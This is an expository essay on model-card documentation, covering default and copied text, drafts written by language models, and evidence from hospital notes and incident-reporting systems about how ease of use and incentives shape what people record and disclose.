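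When a model is built on another, linking to the original model's card may be better than copying its text. If the original developer later discovers a fault and adds it to the card, readers who follow the link will see it, whereas copied text will stay the same. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes a field in which developers name the model they started from. The site then displays that model on the new model's page and lets users search for everything derived from it. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* counted cards that only referred readers elsewhere, at most 1,465 of them, as having no substantive information on risk. That is a fair description of the cards themselves, but some of them may have linked to good information.

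Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced which models were derived from others among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. When a derived model and its original both had model cards, the original's card was on average about twice as long, or around 5,000 characters longer. About 30% of the derived models had cards containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". These phrases appeared only in the cards of fine-tuned models and adapters, which are small add-ons that alter a model's behaviour, and not in those of compressed or merged models. Laufer and colleagues therefore concluded that the phrases came from the software people use for fine-tuning.

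They summarise the trend as "documentation thins". The shorter cards are partly a good sign, because a child model's card doesn't need to repeat the description of the original training data if it links to the parent's card. It should still explain what the new training changed, but the researchers measured length and phrases, not whether cards included that explanation. The 30% is also only a rough estimate of how many cards nobody had edited, because a developer might complete the card but forget to remove the comment, or delete the comment and change nothing else.

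Developers might have listed licences more accurately by copying them from the parent model than by choosing their own. Laufer and colleagues examined 320,065 pairs of parent and child models and found different licences in about 15% of them. The changes tended to go from restrictive to permissive terms, and some of the new licences may have broken the terms of the original. When a developer gives no licence, the Transformers library copies the parent's, so the developer at least starts from the original terms.

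### Copied and imported text in clinical notes

Doctors have worked with default text and copying for much longer than AI developers have, and researchers can compare doctors' notes with test results, orders and sometimes the examination itself.

*Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (Rule, Bedrick and colleagues, 2021) analysed 2.7 million notes from an academic medical centre in Oregon. The typical note grew from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018. In 2018, doctors and other staff typed only 29% of the text, while 56% came from templates and 15% was copied. When the same person had written the patient's previous note, 59% of the typical new note repeated it word for word, up from 48% in 2009. Much of this repetition may have been correct, since a patient's medical history doesn't change between visits, but readers had to get through more old text to find what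 was new.

Copied text can also become false as the patient's condition changes. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) studied 60,127 notes from an intensive care unit at the same centre. Between 2017 and 2022, the copied share of notes by residents (doctors in specialist training) rose from 42% to 56%, while the share they typed or dictated fell from 18% to 9%. A reviewer compared the copied parts of 173 residents' notes with sources such as medication records and scan reports, and found at least one error in 86% of the notes.

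One note included "No new imaging", copied from two days earlier, although the patient had had two scans in the previous 24 hours. In another, a doctor appeared to be stopping a drug because a blood reading had improved, but the reading had since fallen and the patient was back on the drug. Both statements may have been accurate when first written. In 10% of the notes, the whole account of the physical examination came from another author.

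Most of the 521 errors were omissions, such as a treatment the patient was receiving but the note didn't mention, and it is hard to know how many of these a doctor writing from scratch would have avoided. The 58 outdated statements are easier to link to copying, because they were more common in notes with more copied text and less common in notes with more templated text, although both relationships were weak. Templates in this unit imported recent laboratory results from the patient's record, so those values could be current each time a doctor started a note. But the reviewer checked only copied text for errors, and notes with more templated text tend to have less copied text, so the study doesn't prove that the templates were accurate.

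### Examinations that observers could not confirm

*Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019) reports a search for entries about things that may never have happened, unlike outdated text, which was once true. Trained observers followed nine emergency doctors through 180 patient visits at two US hospitals, recorded the conversations and noted each step of the physical examinations. The doctors believed the study was about how they used their time. The researchers later compared the recordings and observations with the doctors' notes.

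This method can check doctors' records of the physical examination and of the review of systems, a set of questions about symptoms in up to 14 body systems, such as the heart or the skin. The observations confirmed only 38.5% of the systems that doctors recorded asking about, and 53.2% of those they recorded examining in a way an observer could verify.

A single phrase accounted for many of the unconfirmed questions. In 97 of 177 notes, the doctor wrote that all other systems were negative, or something equivalent. The researchers counted this as a claim to have covered all 14 systems. Readers can use the published totals to separate the systems covered only by this phrase from those the doctor listed.

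| How the doctor recorded the questions | Systems recorded | Confirmed by the recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Listed the system | 1,304 | 707 (54%) |
| Covered it only with the general phrase | 657 | 48 (7%) |

The doctors who used the phrase had not asked noticeably fewer questions than those who listed every system. They typically covered five systems, compared with four for the others. The two groups differed in how much they claimed to have done.

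Unconfirmed examinations were concentrated in the parts of the body that seemed to matter least. When a patient had an abdominal or urinary complaint, observers could not confirm 3 of 55 recorded examinations of that area, compared with 27 of 33 of the ears, nose and throat. The doctors were apparently much more careful in documenting the patient's complaint than in filling out the rest of the form. An AI developer might similarly report the main test accurately but accept a reassuring default for a use that nobody had considered, which could mislead a later reader who relies on that part of the record.

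The study doesn't show how many of these claims came from templates. Berdahl and colleagues suspected automatically inserted text because it is common in these parts of a note, but they could not separate its effect from that of menus, copying or a doctor's own typing. Observers may also have missed brief examinations. But the researchers resolved doubtful cases in the doctors' favour, and three other doctors withdrew their data, citing privacy, after learning the study's real purpose.

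The doctors also had a reason to record more, because since 1995 US government health insurance had tied payment to what they documented. Berdahl and colleagues recommended that insurers consider removing this incentive to write long notes. An AI developer who earns a higher transparency score or passes a release check by filling every field has a similar incentive to accept text about tests that the team never ran.

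The Transformers defaults avoid the worst of this by leaving the limitations blank. A tool that instead inserted "No known limitations" or "Tested on a diverse range of speakers" would produce a fuller card but give the call centre in Glasgow false information. This could happen without the engineer deciding to lie, if they missed the sentence or didn't bother to remove it.

### Choosing what to fill in automatically

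Default text works well for values that software has measured or recorded, provided the software takes them from the right source. It works badly for judgements, because the training program has no information about how a hospital will use the model or which errors would hurt a patient.

Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* supports this division by assigning the sections to different people. The developer who runs the training is needed for the training procedure and technical specifications, a project organiser for the intended uses, and someone who studies technology's effects on society, such as a lawyer or an ethicist, for the sections on bias and risk. An automatic upload usually involves only the developer, when the model is ready and only the card remains to be finished.

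For the speech model, the division might look like this.

| Field | Suitable default |
|---|---|
| Hyperparameters, software versions and energy use | The recorded value |
| Starting model | Its recorded name, or "The software found no name" |
| Licence | The starting model's licence, marked for the developer to confirm |
| Overall error rate | The measured value, with the name of the test data |
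| Error rate for each accent | The measured values, or "This training run produced no results by accent" |
| Intended and unsuitable uses | None |
| Known failures | A link to the starting model's card, with the team's own entry left blank |

When a value is missing, the default text should say what the software did. Unlike "an unknown dataset", "The software found no name" would be true even when the team knows the dataset's name, and it gives the developer a specific gap to fill.

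Where a judgement is needed, a blank with a good question is safer than a ready-made answer. The studies behind this advice recommended importing less data automatically and prompting doctors for their own thinking. Rule and colleagues cite a study at several medical centres in which residents received a redesigned note template and training in note-writing. Their notes became shorter, timelier and better. The training may explain some of the improvement, so the result doesn't show that a new template alone would be enough.

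The error rate for each accent is the most interesting row because it would disclose something the team might prefer to hide. The default Trainer card reports only the scores from the developer's evaluation, and Hugging Face notes that developers most commonly report overall performance. If the team had labelled its test recordings by accent, the software could calculate the Glaswegian error rate and put it on the card without asking anyone. This would take almost no effort, as with emissions, but it would expose the team much more.

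The team could still remove the figure, but if it had already uploaded the card, the deletion would remain visible, because Hugging Face keeps a history of every change to a model's files. A worried company would more likely turn the option off before the first upload, or stop labelling its recordings by accent. Emissions figures can't show how many companies would do that, since few developers had reason to hide their emissions.

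## Drafts written by a language model

The Transformers library leaves "Intended uses and limitations" blank because the training program records no value that would answer it. A language model can write that section too, along with the rest of the card. Drafting tools vary, but the usual process has four steps:

1. The tool collects the model's repository and, if there is one, the research paper about the model.
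2. For each question on the card, it looks for the passages most likely to contain the answer.
3. A language model writes an answer from those passages.
4. Someone who knows the model checks the draft, corrects it and adds what is missing.

Researchers have mostly tested the first three steps, but the fourth determines whether the card contains anything the team had not already written down.

### The first drafting tools

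Early language models were bad at drafting documentation. In *Unlocking Model Insights*, Singh, Lodwal and colleagues (2023) wrote 20 questions about each of 25 language models and had annotators find the answers in the research papers. An expert graded ChatGPT-3.5's answers for five of the models and found 25% completely correct and 43% partly correct. ChatGPT-3.5 often gave the training hardware as three V100 graphics chips, regardless of the model. A precise wrong answer like this does more harm than boilerplate because it gives readers no reason to doubt it.

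*Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes CardGen, a tool that answers questions from the paper and the README. A language model first picks the sections that look relevant to a question and writes a guess at the answer. CardGen then searches those sections for passages that resemble the guess, since a guess about training data is usually worded more like the right paragraph than the question is. The language model writes the final answer from those passages.

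Human judges compared eight versions of each of 50 model cards, one written by people and seven by different language models. The scores appear to be average ranks, where 8 is the best.

| | Written by people | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 1.92 | 7.28 | 5.99 |
| Objectivity | 2.03 | 7.16 | 6.33 |
| Accuracy | 6.66 | 6.56 | 6.04 |

The human-written cards were the least complete and, by a small margin, the most accurate. But Hugging Face staff had rewritten these cards, so the comparison doesn't show how a generated draft would compare with a card by a developer who knew the model well and was willing to be frank.

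Liu and colleagues also warn that papers and READMEs may contain overstated claims, which the drafts would repeat, particularly in answers about limitations. A developer's exaggerations would then appear in a card that looks like a neutral summary.

### Forty-eight long cards from popular models

The researchers who sorted users' questions by section of the model card have since built two newer tools. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) tested both on 48 models from Hugging Face. They started with the 1,000 most popular models, kept those with English cards of at least 1,000 words, then dropped models derived from others and took only one from each organisation. These are some of the best-documented models on the site, so the results probably overstate how well the tools work.

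The simpler tool, MCTidy, moves the text of an existing card into a standard template. To see what was lost, Toma and colleagues broke each original card into a checklist of separate facts, typically 69. The typical tidied card kept 93.8% of the facts, and the worst kept 47.9%. The lost facts included practical tips, such as adding commas to make a speech generator pause.

In 147 of 1,440 subsections, the researchers also found content that MCTidy had invented or misread. This happened most often under intended users and ethical considerations, each affected in 15 of the 48 cards. In ten cards, MCTidy filled the ethics section with the template's own description of what belongs there. For DeepSeek-V2-Chat, it added broad claims about safety practices that the original card did not make. Toma and colleagues consider such additions vague, easy to spot and low in risk. That seems too generous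 for the safety claims, which readers could mistake for the developer's own assurances.

The second tool, MCGenie, writes a card from scratch. The researchers removed the existing card from each repository and gave the remaining files, along with any paper, to the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. MCGenie doesn't need a search step because the model reads all the files at once. For 22 of the 48 repositories, the files were too large for this until the researchers shortened or removed some of them. The instructions require the model to give a source for every statement and to write "Insufficient information" where the files don't give an answer.

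A jury of language models rated 26 of the 48 drafts (54.17%) entirely correct and found between one and three faulty subsections in each of the other 22. Two jurors compared each subsection with the files it cited, and a third settled disagreements. One of the three was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had written the drafts. Toma and colleagues did not confirm the errors by hand, because that would have taken detailed expertise and a long search through the files. When they checked a similar jury's findings on MCTidy, they rejected 10 of its 38 objections. A developer checking a draft would know the documented model better than the researchers did, but might have less patience for the search.

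In about 60% of the errors, the draft misreported the cited source, for example by giving the wrong size for a dataset. In the draft for Whisper large-v3, a speech recogniser, MCGenie followed the paper and stated that the model divides sound into 80 frequency channels, but the settings file shows that this version uses 128. Newer language models would probably make fewer mistakes of this kind. But the jury checked only whether the text agreed with the files, so a draft could be entirely correct and still leave out the model's worst failure.

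The sections MCGenie left empty are more revealing than its errors. The last column of the table covers the 26 models that had a paper, after the researchers removed the paper.

| Share of cards with the section empty | Original cards | MCGenie's drafts | Drafts without the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing of training data | 42% | 15% | 15% |
| Unsuitable uses | 40% | 33% | 73% |
| Ethical considerations | 27% | 31% | 69% |
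| Caveats | 6% | 25% | 54% |
| Recommendations | 6% | 23% | 77% |

MCGenie did much better than the developers on preprocessing, which it could often work out from technical files. It did worse on caveats and recommendations. In at least nine cases, it left that section empty where the developer had written a caveat. Its caveats and recommendations sections scored between 0.76 and 0.80 for similarity in meaning to the originals, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.9 for whole cards. Developers' caveats may often come from experience with the model that they never recorded in the code or the paper.

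Without the paper, most of the drafts had nothing on unsuitable uses, ethics or caveats. The people who most need help with the card, those uploading a fine-tuned model without a paper, would therefore get drafts with little beyond technical details.

### What the files leave out

A drafting tool rearranges what the developers have already disclosed or written down. The speech-recognition team's results might look like this.

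| What the team knows | Where the information is | What the draft contains |
|---|---|---|
| The learning rate | Settings file | The value |
| The overall error rate | Research paper | The figure, along with any overstatement in the paper |
| One word in three is wrong for strong Glaswegian accents | A colleague's laptop | Nothing, or a general remark about accents |
| Nobody tested the model on children | Nowhere in writing | "Insufficient information" |
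| The model sometimes invents a sentence during a long silence | One engineer's memory | Nothing |

"Insufficient information" is at least true, but a school might not realise it means the team never ran the test. The tool has saved the team from collecting facts that were easy to find and safe to publish. The errors on Glaswegian accents are still as damaging to the company, and the tool cannot find them.

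A company could change this by letting the tool read internal test results, bug reports and messages. The Glaswegian error rate might then appear in the draft, but a worried company could withhold the test results, just as it could turn off automatic reporting of error rates for each accent. The evaluations of CardGen, MCTidy and MCGenie all relied on public material, so they can't show how engineers would react to a draft that revealed something not already public.

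### A larger test with the same blind spot

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested drafting on a much larger scale in *MetaGAI*. They linked 2,541 research papers on models and datasets to the matching code on GitHub and pages on Hugging Face. Because few good cards existed for comparison, they had language models write the reference cards as well. One model sorted passages by section, three small models each wrote a draft, and a larger model checked the drafts against the sources and combined the best parts.

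Ten language models, two of which had also helped to produce the reference cards, then wrote cards from the papers alone. The best, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, filled in 79% of the fields completed in the reference cards, and a panel of language models gave its cards 4.55 out of 5 for quality. Gemma-3-27B filled in almost as many, 73%, but scored only 3.94, so a fuller card was not necessarily rated better. On average, the ten models filled in more than 70% of the fields on subjects such as architecture and performance, but fewer than half of those on ethics.

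The drafts from the three small models that helped to write the reference cards agreed closely on ethical considerations. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the sources mostly contained nothing on the subject and that the models had produced similar filler. A tool that treated agreement between drafts as a sign of quality would give high marks to sections with no information.

Giving the best model the GitHub and Hugging Face pages as well as the paper changed two human raters' average scores by only about 0.02 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of finding details scattered through long documents, which newer models may well do better. But even a perfect score would mean only that a draft had recovered everything the developers had already published, because the reference cards came from the same public sources. The researchers advise treating drafts as preliminary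 and having people review them.

### Risks borrowed from other models

RiskRAG fills in risks that developers leave out by using what people have reported about similar models. Rao and colleagues designed it with 16 AI developers, who wanted each risk to be specific to the model, clearly presented, ranked by importance, tied to real uses and paired with ways to reduce it.

RiskRAG starts from a description of the model and finds the most similar cards in a collection of 2,672. The collection is small because 96% of the risk sections on Hugging Face were copies. The tool also searches 649 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm caused by AI systems. GPT-4o turns the results into short statements of risk, drops those that don't apply to the model, and suggests ways to reduce the rest. RiskRAG then checks each risk against four example uses and ranks it higher if it affects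 more of them or has already caused harm.

This could help the speech team. One incident in the database involves a speech recogniser that invented violent language, particularly during long pauses. If RiskRAG included that risk in its draft, the engineer who had noticed invented sentences would only have to confirm it. The engineer might also find the fault less embarrassing to admit if the draft had presented it as something that happens with similar models.

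The draft could also include a fault that the team's model doesn't have. RiskRAG once listed creating misleading images as a risk of a model that could take images as input but not produce them. For 215 popular models, Rao and colleagues compared the risks retrieved from the ten most similar cards with those on the model's own card. The retrieved risks covered 75% of the risks on the card, but only 20% of the retrieved risks matched any listed there. The researchers examined ten of the models and judged that most of the extra risks were relevant ones the developers had left out. They may be right, since even popular models' cards have gaps, but they did not test the models for these faults.

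The team should therefore check whether a borrowed risk applies to its own model. Readers need to know whether it has done this, as they do when a warning is copied from the starting model's card.

In the first user study, 50 developers imagined that they wanted to use a language model in hiring. Each read a RiskRAG report on one model and the risk sections of an ordinary model card for another, then wrote an email asking a manager to approve one of them. Seventy-four percent preferred RiskRAG. Developers rated it 4.46 out of 5 for covering a wide range of risks, compared with 3.40 for the ordinary card, but their ratings for relevance to the task did not differ clearly.

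In the second study, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two models for tasks such as subtitling broadcasts. They explained their choice, read about the risks and decided again. Raters scored the final explanations for the number of risks, the number of ways to reduce them and the quality of the argument. Developers and designers scored higher with RiskRAG than with ordinary cards, while the improvement for media professionals could easily be due to chance. After reading the RiskRAG report, 82% of developers changed their choice of model, compared with 76% after the ordinary card. RiskRAG was the favourite of 58% of developers, 63% of designers and 70% of media professionals.

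These studies measured what readers preferred and chose. No participant wrote a card for their own model, so the studies can't show whether RiskRAG makes authors disclose more. One developer felt that the ordinary risk section "was actually hiding information about its risks". A longer list of risks would ease that suspicion even if the company still withheld its worst test result.

### Reports that supervisors dictate

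A drafting tool can also start from what the writer knows. After investigating an incident, nursing supervisors at Singapore General Hospital can dictate their findings to NARRATE, a system that combines speech recognition with a language model. It prompts them to describe what happened, why, and what the staff did about it. It then arranges their answers under four headings and leaves a visible marker wherever something important is missing. The supervisor has to correct the draft and deal with every marker before filing the report.

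Teo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Nurse-Led Ambient AI Scribe for Patient Safety Incident Investigation Reports (Project NARRATE)*, compared 75 reports drafted with NARRATE with 75 that supervisors had written in the usual way a few months earlier. All were about falls or problems with medication. Two reviewers scored the reports for completeness on nine items, and the average score out of 18 was 13.6 with NARRATE and 11.8 without it. The NARRATE reports were not longer, averaging 733 words compared with 777. The earlier reports had already described events well, and most of the improvement was in explaining causes and recording what staff had done.

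The reviewers also rated the writing and found it better in seven of eight respects. But they could often recognise a NARRATE report by its headings, so the researchers turned 60 of the reports into plain paragraphs and had the same reviewers score them again.

| Gain with NARRATE | 150 reports as filed | 60 reports in plain paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness (nine items, up to 18 points) | 1.95 | 1.70 |
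| Organised (out of 5) | 1.04 | 0.43 |
| Comprehensible | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Thorough | 0.66 | 0.26* |
| Useful | 0.61 | 0.26* |
| Fair and balanced | 0.54 | 0.13* |
| Draws the findings together | 0.54 | 0.21* |
| Internally consistent | 0.17 | 0.07* |

*The difference could easily be due to chance. All figures take account of supervisors who wrote more than one report.

The gain in completeness largely remained, but five of the seven gains in quality were no longer statistically significant. Small differences are harder to detect in a sample of 60, but all five gains also shrank by more than half, so the layout had probably led reviewers to rate quality more highly. Tidy headings could similarly make a model card seem more thorough.

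The study has other limitations. Supervisors chose whether to use NARRATE, and the hospital has a record of its use for only about 40% of eligible reports, so the users may have been unusually conscientious. No supervisor appears in both groups. The prompts and the scoring were based on the same World Health Organization guidance. The system kept no recordings, so Teo and colleagues could not check the reports' accuracy. They also could not separate the effect of the language model from that of the prompts, the markers or the supervisors' own editing.

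NARRATE still has an advantage over MCGenie because its information comes from someone who looked into the event. If a similar tool asked the speech team, "Which groups did you not test?", the engineer could quickly say "children", and that fact would be in writing for the first time. But an engineer afraid of losing customers could choose not to mention the Glaswegian accents.

### Whether a draft replaces thinking

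Gebru and colleagues opposed automating datasheets because they wanted the documents both to give users facts about a dataset and to make its creators think about their assumptions and the harm the data might do. A machine-written draft may give users those facts but leave the creators with less reason to think about these issues, particularly if it arrives on the day of release, when it is too late for the team to collect different data.

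The objection is convincing for questions that might change what the team does. It is much weaker for routine facts such as the learning rate, because engineers gain no insight from retyping them.

Rao and colleagues see a draft as a starting point. Developers can update it, delete risks that don't apply and think of new ones, which may help those with little motivation to look for harms from scratch. A team that spends less time hunting for settings may also have more time to consider who might be hurt by a wrong transcript.

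Whether drafts written by a language model change what engineers disclose depends on what people do with the time they save. The evaluations of the AI tools do not test this, and none of them had developers review a draft about their own model. The Singapore supervisors had to edit their drafts, but Teo and colleagues did not compare the drafts with the final reports, so nobody knows how much the supervisors changed.

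Engineers may leave errors in a language model's draft, since people often fail to correct other ready-made text. Most developers with a risk section on Hugging Face left the default text in place, and medical residents in intensive care carried outdated sentences from one note to the next. A polished draft could be worse in one respect, because a developer who sees "More information needed" at least knows that something is missing.

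Engineers reviewing a draft can also catch false claims more easily than omissions. An engineer who reads that the model works well on telephone calls may notice if this is wrong, and can use the citation to see where the claim came from. But if the draft doesn't mention children, the engineer has to remember without a prompt that nobody tested the model on them. Toma and colleagues suggest that reviewers concentrate on the sections where MCTidy tends to invent things. That would save time and catch many of the inventions, but it would not restore missing warnings.

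A draft may also make it easier to leave something out on purpose. Someone whose pre-filled tax return omits part of their income can sign it without typing a false figure. Similarly, an engineer who approves a drafted card with no mention of Glaswegian accents may feel less responsible for the omission than one who chose not to mention them when filling in an empty "Limitations" box. The engineer can also blame the tool if a customer complains later.

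Researchers could test how much this matters by giving some engineers test results and a draft model card that makes one false claim and omits one failure, both evident from the results. Other engineers would get the same results and a blank form. If the first group corrected the claim but reported the failure less often than the second, the draft would have made the card more accurate but less candid.

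Until someone runs such a test, it seems safer to have the language model draft the technical sections of the card, with a source for each statement, but not the sections on limitations and unsuitable uses. For those, it could first prompt the engineer to list what the team has seen go wrong and what the team never tested, then edit the answers and add risks from similar models for the engineer to confirm or reject. This would take longer than approving a finished draft, but the engineer would have to think about the documented model's failures before seeing a page that looks complete.

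## Easier reporting of incidents

An engineer checking a drafted model card has to remember failures that nobody wrote down, but an incident report starts with someone who has just seen the failure. For example, a doctor reads a transcript and finds a sentence that the patient never said. The developer will hear about it only if the doctor thinks it is worth reporting, can find the form, has time to fill it in and isn't afraid of the consequences.

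For decades, hospitals have asked busy people to report mistakes and near misses (events that could have done harm but didn't). They have tried shorter forms, telephone lines and forms inside the patient's record. Many changed several things at once, so an effect attributed to an easier form may be partly due to feedback or protection from blame.

### One page instead of three

In 2003, researchers in South Australia introduced a package of changes in ten hospital units and compared those units with ten that carried on as before. They had first asked staff why incidents went unreported. Many doctors did not know what to report or how, and senior doctors feared legal trouble. Staff also mentioned discipline, lack of time and lack of feedback.

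The package dealt with all of these. A one-page form replaced a three-page one, and staff could instead phone a nurse at any hour to have the details entered for them. Reports went first to a patient safety manager, because of concern that some nursing managers used reports against their staff. Staff could leave out their names. The researchers also taught staff what to report and sent newsletters about what investigations had found.

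Over 40 weeks, inpatient units with the package gained about 60 more reports per 10,000 patient-days than the comparison units. Emergency departments gained about 40 more per 10,000 visits, and intensive care units showed no clear gain. The researchers could not assign the city units at random, so some of the difference in reporting may come from other differences between the units.

The trial can't isolate the effect of the shorter form, but some of its details are informative. Staff filed 79% of the reports on the one-page form and 21% by phone, although a call took more than nine minutes on average. Intensive care staff in the city hospitals could also report online but filed only six reports that way. Three units held at least three feedback sessions, and their doctors filed more reports than the doctors in the other seven units combined, though those three units may have been keener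 to report from the start.

Anonymity seems to have affected what people reported. Incidents that often implicate a line manager made up 17.9% of the anonymous reports and 11.7% of the named ones. Reports made on paper and by phone also differed, with 2.3% of those on the form concerning someone's performance, compared with 7.2% of those made by phone. People may find it easier to tell a nurse outside the unit about a colleague's mistake than to write it down, but those who phoned may also have been different from those who used the form.

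The mix of reported incidents broadened. Reports of falls doubled but dropped from 36% to 24% of the total, as staff reported more problems with records, treatment and aggression. Nurses still filed 84% of the reports and doctors only 5%.

### Reports that take a minute or two

Harmful drug reactions are a better test of how ease affects reporting, because a doctor who prescribed a drug correctly has little to fear from reporting its side effects. *Secondary use of electronic health record data* (2010) describes ASTER, a US pilot that let 26 clinicians report drug reactions from inside the patient's electronic record. The software filled in the patient's other illnesses, medicines, weight and laboratory results. Clinicians took an average of 53 seconds to complete and send the form, and they sent 217 reports to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in about six months. Of the 23 who answered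 a survey, 21 had sent no such reports in the previous year.

The pilot had no comparison group, and its clinicians may have been unusually willing to report incidents. But reports rose from almost none to more than 200, which suggests that the effort required was a large part of why clinicians had rarely reported incidents before.

The FDA was less impressed by the reports' content. *Quality assessment of spontaneous triggered adverse event reports* (Brajovic, PiazzaHepp and colleagues, 2012) found that the facts software could easily copy, such as the patient's age and sex, were present and relevant. But a useful description of the reaction and the dates that would connect it to the drug were often missing or contradictory. Laboratory data appeared in 99% of the reports, but the results relevant to the reaction were often missing. Most of the reactions were already on the drug's label.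 The clinicians had rated 23% of the reactions as serious, while a computer algorithm rated 4% as serious.

*Characterizing and Comparing Adverse Drug Events Documented in 2 Spontaneous Reporting Systems* (Lau, Cragg and colleagues, 2024) provides a before-and-after comparison from four hospitals in Vancouver. Staff could keep using an older reporting system or switch to ActionADE, a new one that members of the research team had helped to develop.

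| | Older system | ActionADE |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 26 | 5 |
| Time per report | Up to 20 minutes | 2 minutes or less |
| Who can report | Most hospital staff | Doctors, pharmacists and nurse practitioners |
| Use of the report | Safety monitoring | Safety monitoring, and an alert if a pharmacist tries to dispense the drug to the patient again |

Across the four hospitals, the average number of reports per month rose from 2.9 before ActionADE to 27.2 in its third year. Reports of serious reactions rose from 1.7 to 7.0, so their share of the total fell from about 59% to 26%, although the 59% is based on only three months of data. The easier system therefore led to more reports of serious reactions and many more reports of minor ones.

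ActionADE was also more useful to the person reporting, since the report could protect the patient it described. Lau and colleagues cite this and the practical support the hospitals received as reasons for the increase. They also note that clinicians could record how certain they were and later update or withdraw a report. This may explain why ActionADE received so many reports about hydrochlorothiazide, a blood pressure drug whose harms often have several contributing causes. An engineer who suspects a fault in a model but hasn't traced it would benefit from the same option.

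Each system's records depended heavily on who could use it. Pharmacists filed 92% of the ActionADE reports. Imaging staff, who had filed 45% of the reports in the older system, could not use ActionADE. The most commonly reported cause in the older system was a dye used in scans. Someone looking only at ActionADE might have concluded that the dye rarely caused problems.

### When a link is not enough

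In northern Portugal, the regional drug safety centre had hospitals put links to its online reporting form inside their electronic patient records. Reports from these hospitals rose from 120 in the year before the links to 277 in the year after, then fell to 132. More of the gain lasted in hospitals that no earlier campaign had reached, where reports rose from 47 to 146 and then fell to 110.

*Promoting adverse drug reaction reporting* (Ribeiro-Vaz, Santos and Cruz-Correia, 2016) compares the links with the centre's other efforts, which included workshops on drug reactions for doctors and pharmacists. Centre staff also visited hospital allergy departments and filled in the forms themselves, supervised by a doctor who signed them. The table gives the number of reports in the two years after each change minus the number in the two years before.

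| | All reports | Serious reactions | Unexpected reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links in patient records | +136 | +70 | +3 |
| First workshops | +265 | +126 | +134 |
| Centre's staff collecting cases | +321 | +274 | +123 |

Regulators most need to hear about unexpected reactions, because a drug's existing safety information does not predict them. Almost all of the extra reports from the links described known reactions, so the share of reports describing unexpected ones fell from 38% to 26%.

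The workshops did not shorten the form, but they may have taught people which reactions were worth reporting. Visiting the allergy departments removed most of the effort of reporting and cost the least, at €1.96 per report compared with €15.59 for the links, but it covered only patients with suspected allergies. These comparisons are rough because the campaigns overlapped and reporting was rising anyway. A statistical test that accounted for the existing trend found a clear effect for the first workshops and none for the links.

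*How to promote adverse drug reaction reports using information systems* (Ribeiro-Vaz, Silva and colleagues, 2016), a review by an overlapping team, combined seven projects that had counted reports before and after introducing software. Reports roughly doubled, but six of the projects were followed for only a year, which would miss a decline like the one in Portugal. The largest increase, from 30 reports to 162, came from a Danish system that completed the report whenever a doctor wanted help, so someone other than the doctor did much of the work, as in the Portuguese allergy departments.

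A reporting method that looks easier can also fail to increase reporting. *Texting-Based Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions to Ensure Patient Safety* describes a hospital in the Philippines that let 51 doctors report drug reactions by text message. They sent three reports, while the hospital's 848 resident doctors filed 240 on paper over the same period. The paper system already worked, and texting gave staff a second one to remember.

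### Feedback, teaching and blame

In *Medication Errors in Secondary Care Hospitals in Kuwait*, 30.3% of health workers said that long, complex forms discouraged them from reporting, and 31.3% said the same of getting no response afterwards. A hospital that shortened its form but still didn't respond to reports would address only one of these complaints.

Training staff without introducing a new form can increase reporting, but the results vary. *Effects on incident reporting after educating residents in patient safety* found that resident doctors filed 19 reports in the eight months before a safety course and 44 in the eight months after it began. The increase lasted for another eight months, and a comparison group of residents said their own reporting had not changed. In *Do specialty registrars change their attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards reporting incidents*, a two-day course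 improved 33 doctors' attitudes towards reporting, but they did not report significantly more incidents. *The Role of an Interventional Program for Improving Pharmacovigilance* describes a children's hospital where reports of drug reactions rose sharply during a campaign but had returned to their old level a year later.

Hospital staff still fear punishment when they report incidents through software instead of on paper. *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* found that most maternity services now use electronic reporting systems, but that punitive workplaces, heavy workloads and poor design often make these systems less effective.

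None of these studies varied ease, feedback and anonymity separately. ASTER and the Portuguese links changed little except the effort of reporting, but they mainly drew reports of known reactions, which carry little blame. The South Australian study is the only controlled comparison that included a shorter form for incidents where someone may be at fault, and it also changed who read the reports.

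### Why more reports can be good news

A count of reports depends on two things:

reports = incidents × share of incidents reported

Suppose the imagined speech-recognition model makes 200 potentially harmful errors in a group of clinics in March, and staff report four of them (2%). The team then adds a reporting button beside the transcript and releases a better version of the model. In April the model makes 150 such errors, and staff report 30 of them (20%). Reports have risen more than sevenfold while errors have fallen by a quarter, so a manager who sees only the reports might withdraw the better model.

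Readers can just as easily mistake few reports for few incidents. Croatian health professionals sent the national regulator ten reports about medical devices in 2019, when the country's hospitals treated 715,639 inpatients. In *Analysis of health care professionals’ incident reports on medical devices in Croatia*, Šimunović, Kranjčec and colleagues (2023) take this as a sign of extensive underreporting, since so few incidents among so many patients is hard to believe. They also cite research linking higher reporting rates to a stronger safety culture.

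After an emergency department in a US hospital introduced its own reporting tool, reports from its doctors rose from 81 in 2009 to 561 in 2012. *Voluntary Medical Incident Reporting Tool to Improve Physician Reporting of Medical Errors* attributes this partly to doctors becoming more comfortable with reporting. That is more plausible than a sevenfold increase in errors, but the department had no separate measure of its doctors' errors, so the figures can't rule out some increase.

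The speech team could settle the matter by checking a random sample of 1,000 transcripts each month, regardless of what users reported. If the error rate in the sample stayed level while reports rose, the team would know that reporting had improved. Without such a sample, the team would have to rely on weaker evidence, such as a change in the mix of reports. In Vancouver, serious reactions became a smaller share of the total as reporting became easier, as would be expected if staff had previously reported mainly the worst cases.

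For the same reason, it would be unfair to rank AI companies by how many incidents they report, since the company with the most reports may have the worst model or may simply make incidents the easiest to report.

### What people write once they report

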